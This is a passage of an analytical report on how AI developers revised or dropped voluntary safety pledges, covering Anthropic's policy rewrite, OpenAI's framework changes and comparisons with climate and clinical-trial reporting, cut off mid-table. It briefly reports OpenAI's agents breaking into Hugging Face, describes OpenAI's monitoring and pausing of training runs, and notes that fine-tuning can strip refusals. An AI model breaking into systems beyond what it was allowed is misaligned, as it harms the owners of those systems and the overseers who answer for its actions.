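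So far, Anthropic has done more than this minimum. It had not classed any of its models as highly capable when it gave METR a private version of the August report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for AI research. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, according to Zinner, though most researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

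Few people outside Anthropic could have found this disagreement without the review. But METR could only publish what Anthropic allowed, and Anthropic removed a lot. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

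The additions help outsiders see what Anthropic is doing, but they do not restrict it. Anthropic could conclude in a Risk Report that a model is too dangerous and still release it. Williams and Freund suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept without falling behind competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

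### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and summarised the changes in a blog post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version reduced the risk levels to two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development.

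The most widely reported change was that OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the framework's risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) made this the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI rated how well each model could change people's minds, and a high enough rating could block a release. Under the new version, it planned to manage persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a restriction on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

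These measures regulate what people do with a model after release, but they do not give OpenAI a test that could stop the release. The company's reason was that it would only track risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo, but its blog post did not specify which of these conditions persuasion fails. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found the reasoning unconvincing and quoted the old Critical threshold, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which is hard to see as anything but severe.

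OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework. A year later, it partly restored the subject, as harmful manipulation, in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators.

OpenAI also added a clause saying it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the overall risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

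OpenAI's clause rests on the same reasoning as Anthropic's rewrite ten months later, but it is narrower. OpenAI kept its ordinary requirements and added an exception, much as Anthropic had done earlier with its footnote, while Anthropic's rewrite made the ordinary requirement depend on competitors. OpenAI's framework also requires it to tell the public if it uses the exception.

The blog post left out at least one change. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that OpenAI had dropped its general requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model extra training on chosen examples. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could use it to improve the model's knowledge of the subject or to make the model stop refusing. Testing only the original model may therefore underestimate what a determined person could get from it.

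OpenAI's list of changes covers persuasion, the risk levels, the clause about competitors and new kinds of internal report, but does not mention fine-tuned models. The revision as a whole reaches step 4 of the notice scale, because OpenAI named and explained its main changes in public, but the deletion that Adler found is at step 2. The announcement probably made this quiet edit harder to notice, since most readers would rely on the company's own summary.

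OpenAI did not give a good reason in the post for dropping the tests, though it may have had one. The tests take time and may reveal little about a model that customers cannot fine-tune.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the framework's clearer structure and its new attention to models that might act against their developers while in internal use. But it also says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

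### Have four developers weakened their promises to pause?

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strong action on AI risk, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or eliminated an earlier commitment to pause development if their systems approached dangerous thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

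Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. The highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal. Axios points out that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Those shared concerns could easily affect the grades. They matter less for the claim about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing an old framework with a new one.

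The finding is clearly right about Anthropic, which removed its general promise to pause and kept a conditional one. It is fair to say that OpenAI weakened its pledge, since the clause about competitors gives the company a way out, but it would be wrong to say that OpenAI eliminated it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reaches the Critical level still needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI would break the framework if it continued developing such a model without them.

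The claim is harder to assess for Google and Meta because Axios does not say which passages the reviewers thought the two companies had weakened, or when. The finding about them therefore depends on the panel's judgement, which is weaker evidence than the texts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies.

All four companies also signed the Seoul commitments, in which the promise to stop is still in force. Anthropic and OpenAI have written exceptions into their own policies that depend on what competitors do, but the Seoul promise has no such exceptions.

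### OpenAI's stricter rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would change the framework accordingly. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on 7 August it had disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

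The main gap in the 2025 framework was that it required safeguards during development only once a model reached Critical. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as its earlier Sol model can use tools. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

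OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. These figures are OpenAI's own, but they describe a real loss of computing power and time. OpenAI was slowing down while its competitors carried on, something Anthropic had decided in February it could no longer promise to do.

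OpenAI said the changes were part of a wider tightening of standards, not just a response to the Hugging Face attack. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the framework, which largely dates from 2023.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by mid-November 2026. When it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI had given no publication date in August, so it has not missed a deadline.

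Until the text appears, it is too early to credit OpenAI with a stricter pledge. A blog post about current practice is easier to abandon than a framework. OpenAI also advertised "stronger requirements" in its April 2025 post, which did not mention the change to fine-tuning tests.

Accounts also differ on who would carry out the new rules. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

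### How close was each pledge to taking effect?

A company gives up little when it withdraws a promise about a distant danger, but much more if the promise was about to stop it from doing something.

| Pledge | Changed | When it applied or would have mattered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | 24 February 2026 | 10 November 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that it had met its AI research threshold | 259 days |
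| OpenAI: release nothing above "medium" risk | 15 April 2025 | By 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High for cybersecurity | At most 296 days |
| OpenAI: test fine-tuned versions | 15 April 2025 | Already in force | None |
| OpenAI: safeguards for Critical models, which it plans to extend | Announced 18 August 2026 | 7 August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Already in use for 11 days |

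The figure for Anthropic is approximate, because the threshold changed in the meantime. Anthropic also based its November decision on "what we expect from future models". It still did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, although it called that assessment uncertain. The gap may have been shorter, though, because METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, less than five months after the rewrite, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thought in November that it already had, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

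Under the old policy, if Anthropic had found that a model had crossed this threshold, it could have shown that it had the required safeguards, paused, or used the footnote about competitors. The new policy requires it to pursue its plans for security research, extensive logging of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The promise to delay probably does not apply, since OpenAI had released Astra two months earlier and Anthropic could hardly show that no competitor was close. Anthropic wrote in the November filing that it was still "evaluating the implications".

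Anthropic wrote in February that it was preparing for a situation it expected to face, so it had at least foreseen the conflict. The timing does not prove that it dropped the promise because the promise was about to constrain it. Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to decide whether to keep it, so nobody learned whether it would have paused.

OpenAI's promise about "medium" risk is a less clear case, because the 2025 framework changed the risk levels as well as the rule. A High rating also describes a model's abilities, not the risk that remains after safeguards. Still, within ten months OpenAI released a model that there would have been serious doubt about releasing under the old limit.

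The requirement to test fine-tuned models was already part of OpenAI's testing of new models, so removing it immediately reduced what the company had promised to do. It was also the change that OpenAI left out of its announcement.

The August 2026 decision is the only one in the table that OpenAI made after a pledge had begun to disrupt its operations. By then the company had halted many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs, and it announced that it would extend the safeguards to more of its work.

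## Is an openly announced change still a broken promise?

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, it announced the change and explained why. People who accept these facts still disagree about whether the company broke its promise. Its defenders think it amended a policy it had always said it would amend. Critics reply that people had relied on the promise and never released the company from it. Others think the openness made the breach less serious but could not restore what people had lost.

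Zvi Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's sharper critics on this subject, writes on his blog, thezvi, that essentially nobody wants the company to keep its old commitments purely because it made them. People disagree about whether Anthropic owes anyone anything for changing its mind, and whether they should trust its next promise less.

### The case that Anthropic only amended a policy

In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the policy "was always planned to be a living document". It had said similar things from the start, in September 2023, when it called its commitments "our current best guess, and an early iteration" and said its board would have to approve any changes.

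On this view, Anthropic doesn't violate a policy by replacing it through the proper procedure, just as a parliament doesn't break a law by repealing it. Anthropic would violate the new policy if, for example, it did not get the approvals the policy requires and still relied heavily on the argument that rival models were just as dangerous.

The fullest defence of announced changes is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite. He writes that he had always thought of the 2023 policy as a first version, and that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious design if he had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable. He wants critics to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself.

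Karnofsky also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. This weakens his defence, because telling readers that a policy will change does not tell them which parts might be removed. A commenter on the essay, aysja, argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the rule that a dangerous enough model would trigger a pause, which many saw as the point of the policy.

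### Does a promise that the company can revise constrain anything?

Contract lawyers use the term "illusory promise" for one that binds only as long as the speaker wishes. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of US contract law, explains that words which leave performance entirely optional are not a promise. For example, "I will buy your car on Friday if I still want to" gives the seller no assurance of a sale.

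A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company that made it. If Anthropic could drop its promise whenever keeping it would hurt the company, the promise amounted to "we will pause if we still want to". In that case, the defence that Anthropic broke no promise holds only because it had never made one, even though it called its statement a commitment.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this objection in the comments on Karnofsky's essay. He imagined telling a worried user that his site's privacy policy commits it never to share private messages, then using the policy's amendment clause to change it and share them. The user would rightly feel cheated, even though the site had followed its own procedure. The example is somewhat harsher than Anthropic's case, because the user could not take back messages they had sent, while Anthropic changed its rules for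 future models. But someone who had taken a job at Anthropic because of the promise would be in much the same position.

A promise can be binding even if the company that made it has the power to amend it. In *In re Halliburton* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court upheld an employer's promise to arbitrate disputes with its staff, although the employer could amend or end the scheme. Amendments could not affect disputes the employer already knew about, and it had to give ten days' notice before ending the scheme. The case is only an analogy, because Anthropic's pledge is not a contract with the public. Anthropic had to get its board's approval for changes and publish the new text, but it had no minimum notice period.

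Karnofsky answers that revising the policy was slow and hard. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year. He also credits the old policy with affecting how the company worked. Protecting models against jailbreaks required many departments with other priorities to cooperate, and he doubts that they would have done so without a public goal. When staff considered weakening a safeguard, someone would often point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report.

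This is an insider's testimony, but it is specific and good evidence that a revisable pledge can influence a company's daily work. It is much weaker evidence that such a pledge can influence a decision as expensive as a pause. Karnofsky himself does not believe any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

Karnofsky expects embarrassment to push Anthropic to meet its new safety goals, but he also wants people to stop presuming that a loosened commitment is a bad sign, which could weaken that pressure. Mowshowitz objects that people's anger at broken commitments was what enforced them. Karnofsky could answer that a company should be embarrassed if it drops a goal because it failed to do the work, but not if the goal turned out to be a mistake. Outsiders would have to judge which had happened, usually from the company's own account.

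Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that he would accept the word "commitment" if Anthropic clearly identified something it could not change whenever it saw a need, at least not without following a slower, clear procedure.

### Who relied on the promise?

Mowshowitz's main charge is that people made important decisions because of what Anthropic and its staff had told them. Much of his evidence comes from conversations about the policy, in which employees often sounded more certain than its wording.

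When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some also said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

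Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, wrote that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more interested in strict regulation. He thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that the company had also used them to attract investors.

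Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this criticism. According to thezvi, he said the early text and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement, including his own. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, though he thought earlier talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disagreed about regulation, because he understood the voluntary commitments as a way to show that such rules worked and so make laws more likely.

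Hubinger says his comment described where the policy drew its lines and did not predict that Anthropic would never move them. This fits his literal words, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, which depended on whether the lines would stay in place.

Karnofsky said he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who acted on it. The complaint is fair, because much of the evidence is one side's memory of private conversations. Habryka offers one fairly concrete example. When people told him that the United States had to beat China to powerful AI, he would answer that China could steal the models, and they would reply that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. Habryka doesn't name the people or any particular decision they made, but they were clearly using the commitment to reason about strategy.

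### To whom did Anthropic make the promise?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains promises by the value of assurance. According to his *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), people often want to be able to count on what somebody else will do, and a promise gives them that. Roughly, one person owes another performance when:

1. the first person deliberately leads the second to expect some action, unless the second agrees to go without it;
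2. the first knows that the second wants this assurance;
3. the first acts in order to provide it, and has good reason to think that this has worked;
4. each of them knows all of this about the other.

Whoever makes a promise must keep it unless there is a special justification for not doing so or the promisee consents. Only the promisee can waive the promise.

Scanlon also describes a weaker duty for people who lead others to expect something without promising it. They must take reasonable steps to prevent the losses this may cause, and a timely warning can be enough. A warning doesn't fulfil a promise, because the person who was given the promise wanted the act itself. A well-timed announcement could therefore have met Anthropic's duty in full only if the company had created an expectation without making a promise.

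It is hard to say who could have released Anthropic, because the promise had several possible recipients:

| Possible promisee | What assurance they had | Could they release Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | A published policy | In principle, but nobody can ask everyone |
| Critics and recruits | The policy, and in some cases direct assurances from staff | Yes, but each only for themselves |
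| Governments that received the Seoul commitments | A text that the company signed and a government holds | Perhaps, for the promises in that text |

In October 2024, Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment", which suggests the promisee was the public. But most people have never heard of the policy, so it cannot have given them any assurance. Scanlon's conditions are a much better fit for the critic or job applicant who asked an employee whether Anthropic would really pause and was told it would.

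Anthropic's board could not release the company from its promise, because the board acts for the company and a company cannot excuse itself by holding a vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more separate from the company, but neither the public nor the people who spoke to Anthropic's staff authorized it to give up their claims. Following the amendment procedure therefore releases Anthropic only if the people it assured understood that the promise could be changed that way.

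In practice, a company that makes an unconditional promise to an open-ended group can never get everyone's consent to drop it. If the company might want to change the promise later, it has to say so when it makes the promise.

### What if keeping the promise would do harm?

Karnofsky argues that keeping the promise could have made the world less safe. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers in that time without a pause, possibly lasting years, or a comparable slowdown. He expected that if Anthropic paused alone, rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff.

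He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone of the danger. More than nine months after activating its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, and despite a large controlled trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from weapons was high. A company that paused without stronger evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

These are serious reasons to change the policy, and Scanlon's account leaves room for a special justification. But a good reason to break a promise does not make it any less of a promise. A builder who stops work on a roof because the walls are unsafe is right to stop, but still owes the owner an explanation, and perhaps help keeping the rain out. Habryka likewise thinks the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its promises.

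The justification is weaker if Anthropic should have seen the problem coming. Karnofsky had worked on the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, and METR had already suggested an exception for a developer whose rivals rushed ahead in its first post on the subject. Anthropic wrote a much narrower exception into its first version. Karnofsky replies that hopes for regulation were near their peak then, and that someone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected a very different 2026. That explains some of the company's optimism, but it is a less convincing excuse for its staff's unqualified assurances, because a promise to hold back is most useful when conditions turn out badly.

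### What does candour repair?

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), writing in a personal capacity, describe their first reaction to the rewrite as "rather negative", mainly because dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Their view became more positive as they studied the new reports and safety goals.

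They compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use its exception for careless competitors, or drop the promise openly and add other measures. They preferred the open change because they thought honesty about the company's limits was better than a commitment it would not keep.

Williams and Freund could accept the change partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Replacing the promise with regular risk reports can look like a gain to a reader who never believed it, but someone who chose an employer because of that promise has lost much more. Williams and Freund acknowledge that some people have lost trust in Anthropic, and think it can regain that trust only by following its new policy. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

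Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic for its candour. He thinks breaking its commitments openly showed more integrity than breaking them silently later would have, especially just before a release. But he does not think the admission spares the company the consequences. One is that he no longer accepts its use of the word "committed". When Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy" as a compromise, Mowshowitz answered that the right word was "intending".

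Announcing a change openly helps people who still have a decision to make. A researcher considering a job offer in March 2026 could read the new policy before deciding. But the announcement does little for someone who had joined two years earlier, or for an official who had accepted voluntary commitments in place of a law.

### What had Anthropic said, and how much warning did it give?

Whether the change was a breach depends heavily on what Anthropic said about revising the policy when it made the promise. The written record is mixed. Anthropic opened the policy's first version by describing a framework that "will evolve over time" but would also "establish clear expectations and accountability". Mowshowitz says the same version set a much higher bar for altering commitments than Anthropic later applied. Thomas admits that no version made clear what a "commitment" meant in a document the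 company expected to amend.

It is arguable whether Anthropic broke a promise to people who read only its documents. Their language about evolving covers new thresholds and safeguards well, but applying it to the removal of the commitment to pause is a stretch. The case for a breach is stronger for people who say employees told them, without qualification, that the company would pause. If their accounts are accurate, Anthropic broke a promise to them, even if its amendment procedure allowed the change.

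How much warning people had also matters. According to Thomas, discussion of something like the new policy was widely accessible to Anthropic's staff by January 2025, and drafts close to the final version were visible even more widely for at least three months before its release. The public learned of the change on the day it took effect. Mowshowitz reports that the board had approved it only "very recently".

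The warning was longer if measured up to the point when the promise might have forced a pause. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it was choosing to restructure the policy before it reached the higher safety levels. Karnofsky defends this timing, arguing that a last-minute change would have signaled to other developers that they could scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

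That is a good reason to act early, but it is also a reason to object to the year in which only insiders knew the promise was in doubt. Throughout 2025, an applicant could have chosen Anthropic partly because of a rule that its staff were discussing how to replace. The company could have said publicly that the rule was under review without a finished policy or its board's approval.

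## How common is each kind of failure where someone has counted?

Individual cases can't show how often AI companies break their pledges, because critics and reporters write mostly about pledges that go wrong. Calculating a failure rate requires a full list of promises, including the ones companies kept. Researchers have made such counts for the White House and Seoul commitments, but they did not sort the failures by kind. Researchers who study corporate climate targets and clinical trials have come closer to that.

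### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. On each of 30 indicators, they gave a company one point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

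The average score was 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies earned credit for 256 of the 480 combinations.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, and either figure is the lowest for any commitment. The difference matches the effect of one company's score, Palantir's, which they list as zero in one place but as full marks in their score tables.

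A low score on security is hard to interpret. Companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their weights, and only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, promises the public any information. If a company did the work and kept it private, the study counts it as undone. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which was not part of the study, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking abilities but did not publish the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). It would get no credit for those tests under this method.

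The method can also be too generous. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, but half of the companies made no models that produce either, so most of those got full marks without having to do anything. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct contradicted it.

The scores for the sixth commitment are the most reliable, because a company breaks that commitment by not reporting. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got credit for reporting safety evaluations. Even here, the kind of failure behind a zero is unclear. The company may have missed the cutoff, decided that its model was out of scope, or never intended to publish anything.

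### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and four more have since joined them, making twenty in all. An early, undated version of METR's list shows eleven published frameworks. METR counted twelve in March 2025 and still counted twelve that December.

According to METR, six of the other eight companies had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's list includes no explanation from any of the eight, so the six are best classed as missed deadlines. IBM and Samsung would be reinterpretations if they claimed their documents satisfied the promise, but METR reports no such claim.

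METR counts whether a framework exists, which is a low bar. On its list, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published one, so 63% kept the promise by that measure. The Midas Project reported on 19 February 2025 that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise, so 38% kept it by this stricter measure. At least four companies must therefore have published a framework that the Midas Project considered incomplete. It gave six companies an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

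Later grades also show that having a framework does not guarantee a pass. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but xAI, which had published a framework, also got a failing grade.

### Sorting changes by whether the company disclosed them

No dataset of AI pledges appears to sort failures into all four modes. The closest is *Silent Revision* (2026), a study that compares successive versions of safety frameworks. It classifies each change by whether it weakens the framework and by what the company told readers:

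- The change is *announced* if the company disclosed it. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is one example. Another is OpenAI's clause about less careful competitors, which is item 11 in the changelog of its 2025 framework.
- The change is *silent* if the company gave an account of its revisions that left this one out. OpenAI added a footnote saying that fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model below the High threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. None of the changelog's twelve items mentions it.
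- The company gave *no account* if it did not explain the change anywhere. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and published no explanation.

The method also detects small changes of wording. In one framework, a company changed "will be updated through red-teaming", said of its safety case, to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

This method can measure quiet edits and announced revisions, but it can't detect missed deadlines or reinterpretations, because those don't change the text.

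### Climate targets that disappeared

Companies also make voluntary public promises about their greenhouse gas emissions, and mostly report their own progress. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracks 1,041 firms whose targets ended in 2020, using their yearly reports to CDP, which runs the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures. It includes only targets that lasted more than three years and covered most of a firm's emissions from its operations or the energy it bought.

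| Outcome | What the firm told CDP | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | It reached the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | It reported on the target to the end and had not reached it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | It stopped reporting on the target before the end and had not reached it | 320 | 30.7% |

For every firm that reported missing its target, between three and four stopped mentioning theirs. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year. The airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

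Some of the firms had replaced their old target with a more ambitious one, so a target that disappeared was not always a failure. For firms that had promised to cut their total emissions, Jiang and colleagues used the firms' reported emissions to calculate that 63.2% of those whose targets disappeared would have missed them. If the same was true of all 320 firms, about 202 of them missed their targets without saying so. Together with the 88 reported failures, this would make the failure rate about 28%, more than three times the reported figure. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of them.

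Firms that reported a failure to CDP were often less open with the public. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The press covered only the failures of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, which had all already admitted them. The researchers found no coverage of the 320 disappearances.

Firms that missed their targets also saw no significant response in share prices, trading volume, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when firms first announced their targets, so a firm could benefit from announcing a target and lose little by missing it.

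FedEx and Kraft Heinz may be exceptions. After news articles about their failures, their shares did about 4% and 6% worse than expected, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the next year. These two cases are weak evidence for the researchers' concern that firms that admit a failure may suffer more than firms that hide one.

### Clinical trials that changed their outcomes

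Before a clinical trial begins, researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, so that they can't choose the most flattering results afterwards. Under CONSORT, a widely used set of reporting guidelines, they may change the outcomes if they disclose and explain the change.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those in the original protocol, or in the registry if no protocol was available. They counted a declared change as correct reporting, so they measured only undeclared changes.

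Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. Thirteen trials left out a primary outcome, one of the main results the trial was meant to measure. Researchers also added 365 outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial, and disclosed 13.7% of all the outcomes they added.

The trials had an average of 12 secondary outcomes, and leaving out one was enough for a trial to count toward the 87%. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether a change affected the trial's conclusions, so the figure does not mean that most of the trials reached the wrong conclusion. They also cite a review of 27 earlier studies, in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in their primary outcomes.

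They wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* accepted every letter they received, at least online, and the *BMJ* formally corrected one trial.

In their defence, editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that any interested reader could compare the documents, but the checks had taken Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. They also denied ever requiring authors to comply with CONSORT, although CONSORT listed the journal as an endorser. Editors at both the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned ones they printed.

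*Annals* argued that researchers often find their original plans were poor, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". Defenders of revised AI safety frameworks make much the same point. It is a good reason to let people change their plans, but not to let them do so without telling readers.

### What carries over to AI companies

In all three fields, people make a public promise, often with a date, and then report on their own performance with weak outside checks. The medical journals had editors, reviewers and public standards, and still let most undeclared changes through. A company's changelog is therefore poor evidence that it has disclosed every change, unless someone has compared it with the pledge's text.

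The percentages themselves don't carry over to AI pledges. Climate researchers can study large groups of companies. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025. Only twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, so each one changes the rate by five percentage points. Climate targets and trial outcomes are also easier to check, because a firm can report its emissions in tonnes and a trial's registry entry lists what the researchers planned to measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that AI safety frameworks are often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them.

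Watchdogs and journalists also follow the leading AI developers much more closely than reporters followed the 88 firms that missed their climate targets, so they probably catch a larger share of failures at OpenAI or Anthropic. This may not be true of less prominent signatories such as the Technology Innovation Institute.

### Why silent lapses go uncounted

A count of failures includes every announced revision but only the silent lapses that outsiders find. Suppose companies announce 10 revisions and let 30 other pledges lapse silently, and outsiders find 10 of those lapses. Silent lapses will seem to be half of the failures when they are three-quarters. If outsiders look harder the next year and find 20 of 30 silent lapses, such lapses will seem to have doubled even though the companies behaved no differently.

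The same bias distorts comparisons between companies. Many of Anthropic's changes are well documented partly because it keeps old versions of its policy and publishes changelogs. Critics have less to find when a company keeps no public archive, so ranking companies by known failures would penalise good record-keeping.

Researchers could estimate how many silent changes they have missed by having two teams search the same documents independently. Suppose one team finds 12 changes, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's ten, or 60%. If its 12 changes are also 60% of all the changes, the total is about 20. The two teams found 16 between them, so they missed about four. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. For AI pledges the estimate would probably be too low, because watchdogs read one another's work and tend to look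 at the same companies.

A better approach is to start with a complete list of promises and check each one when it comes due, as the climate researchers did. That would be manageable for the dated promises of twenty companies. Someone would still have to judge whether a promise had failed if it had no date or if the company interpreted it narrowly.

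## Which features of a pledge predict the way it fails?

Nobody has yet followed a complete list of AI pledges to see how each one ends. But political scientists have studied how rules stop doing what their makers intended. Their work gives some reason to expect a promise with a deadline to fail differently from one on an old web page.

### Blocking and discretion

James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), argue that the way a rule changes depends largely on whether its supporters can block a change and how much discretion the rule leaves to whoever interprets or enforces it. A rule that pays unemployment benefits only to people who are "actively seeking work" leaves a lot of discretion, because an official has to decide what counts as seeking.

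The two conditions combine in four ways:

| Can supporters block a change? | Discretion | Expected kind of change | Closest failure of an AI pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Little | Layering: somebody adds new rules on top of the old one or beside it | None of the four modes |
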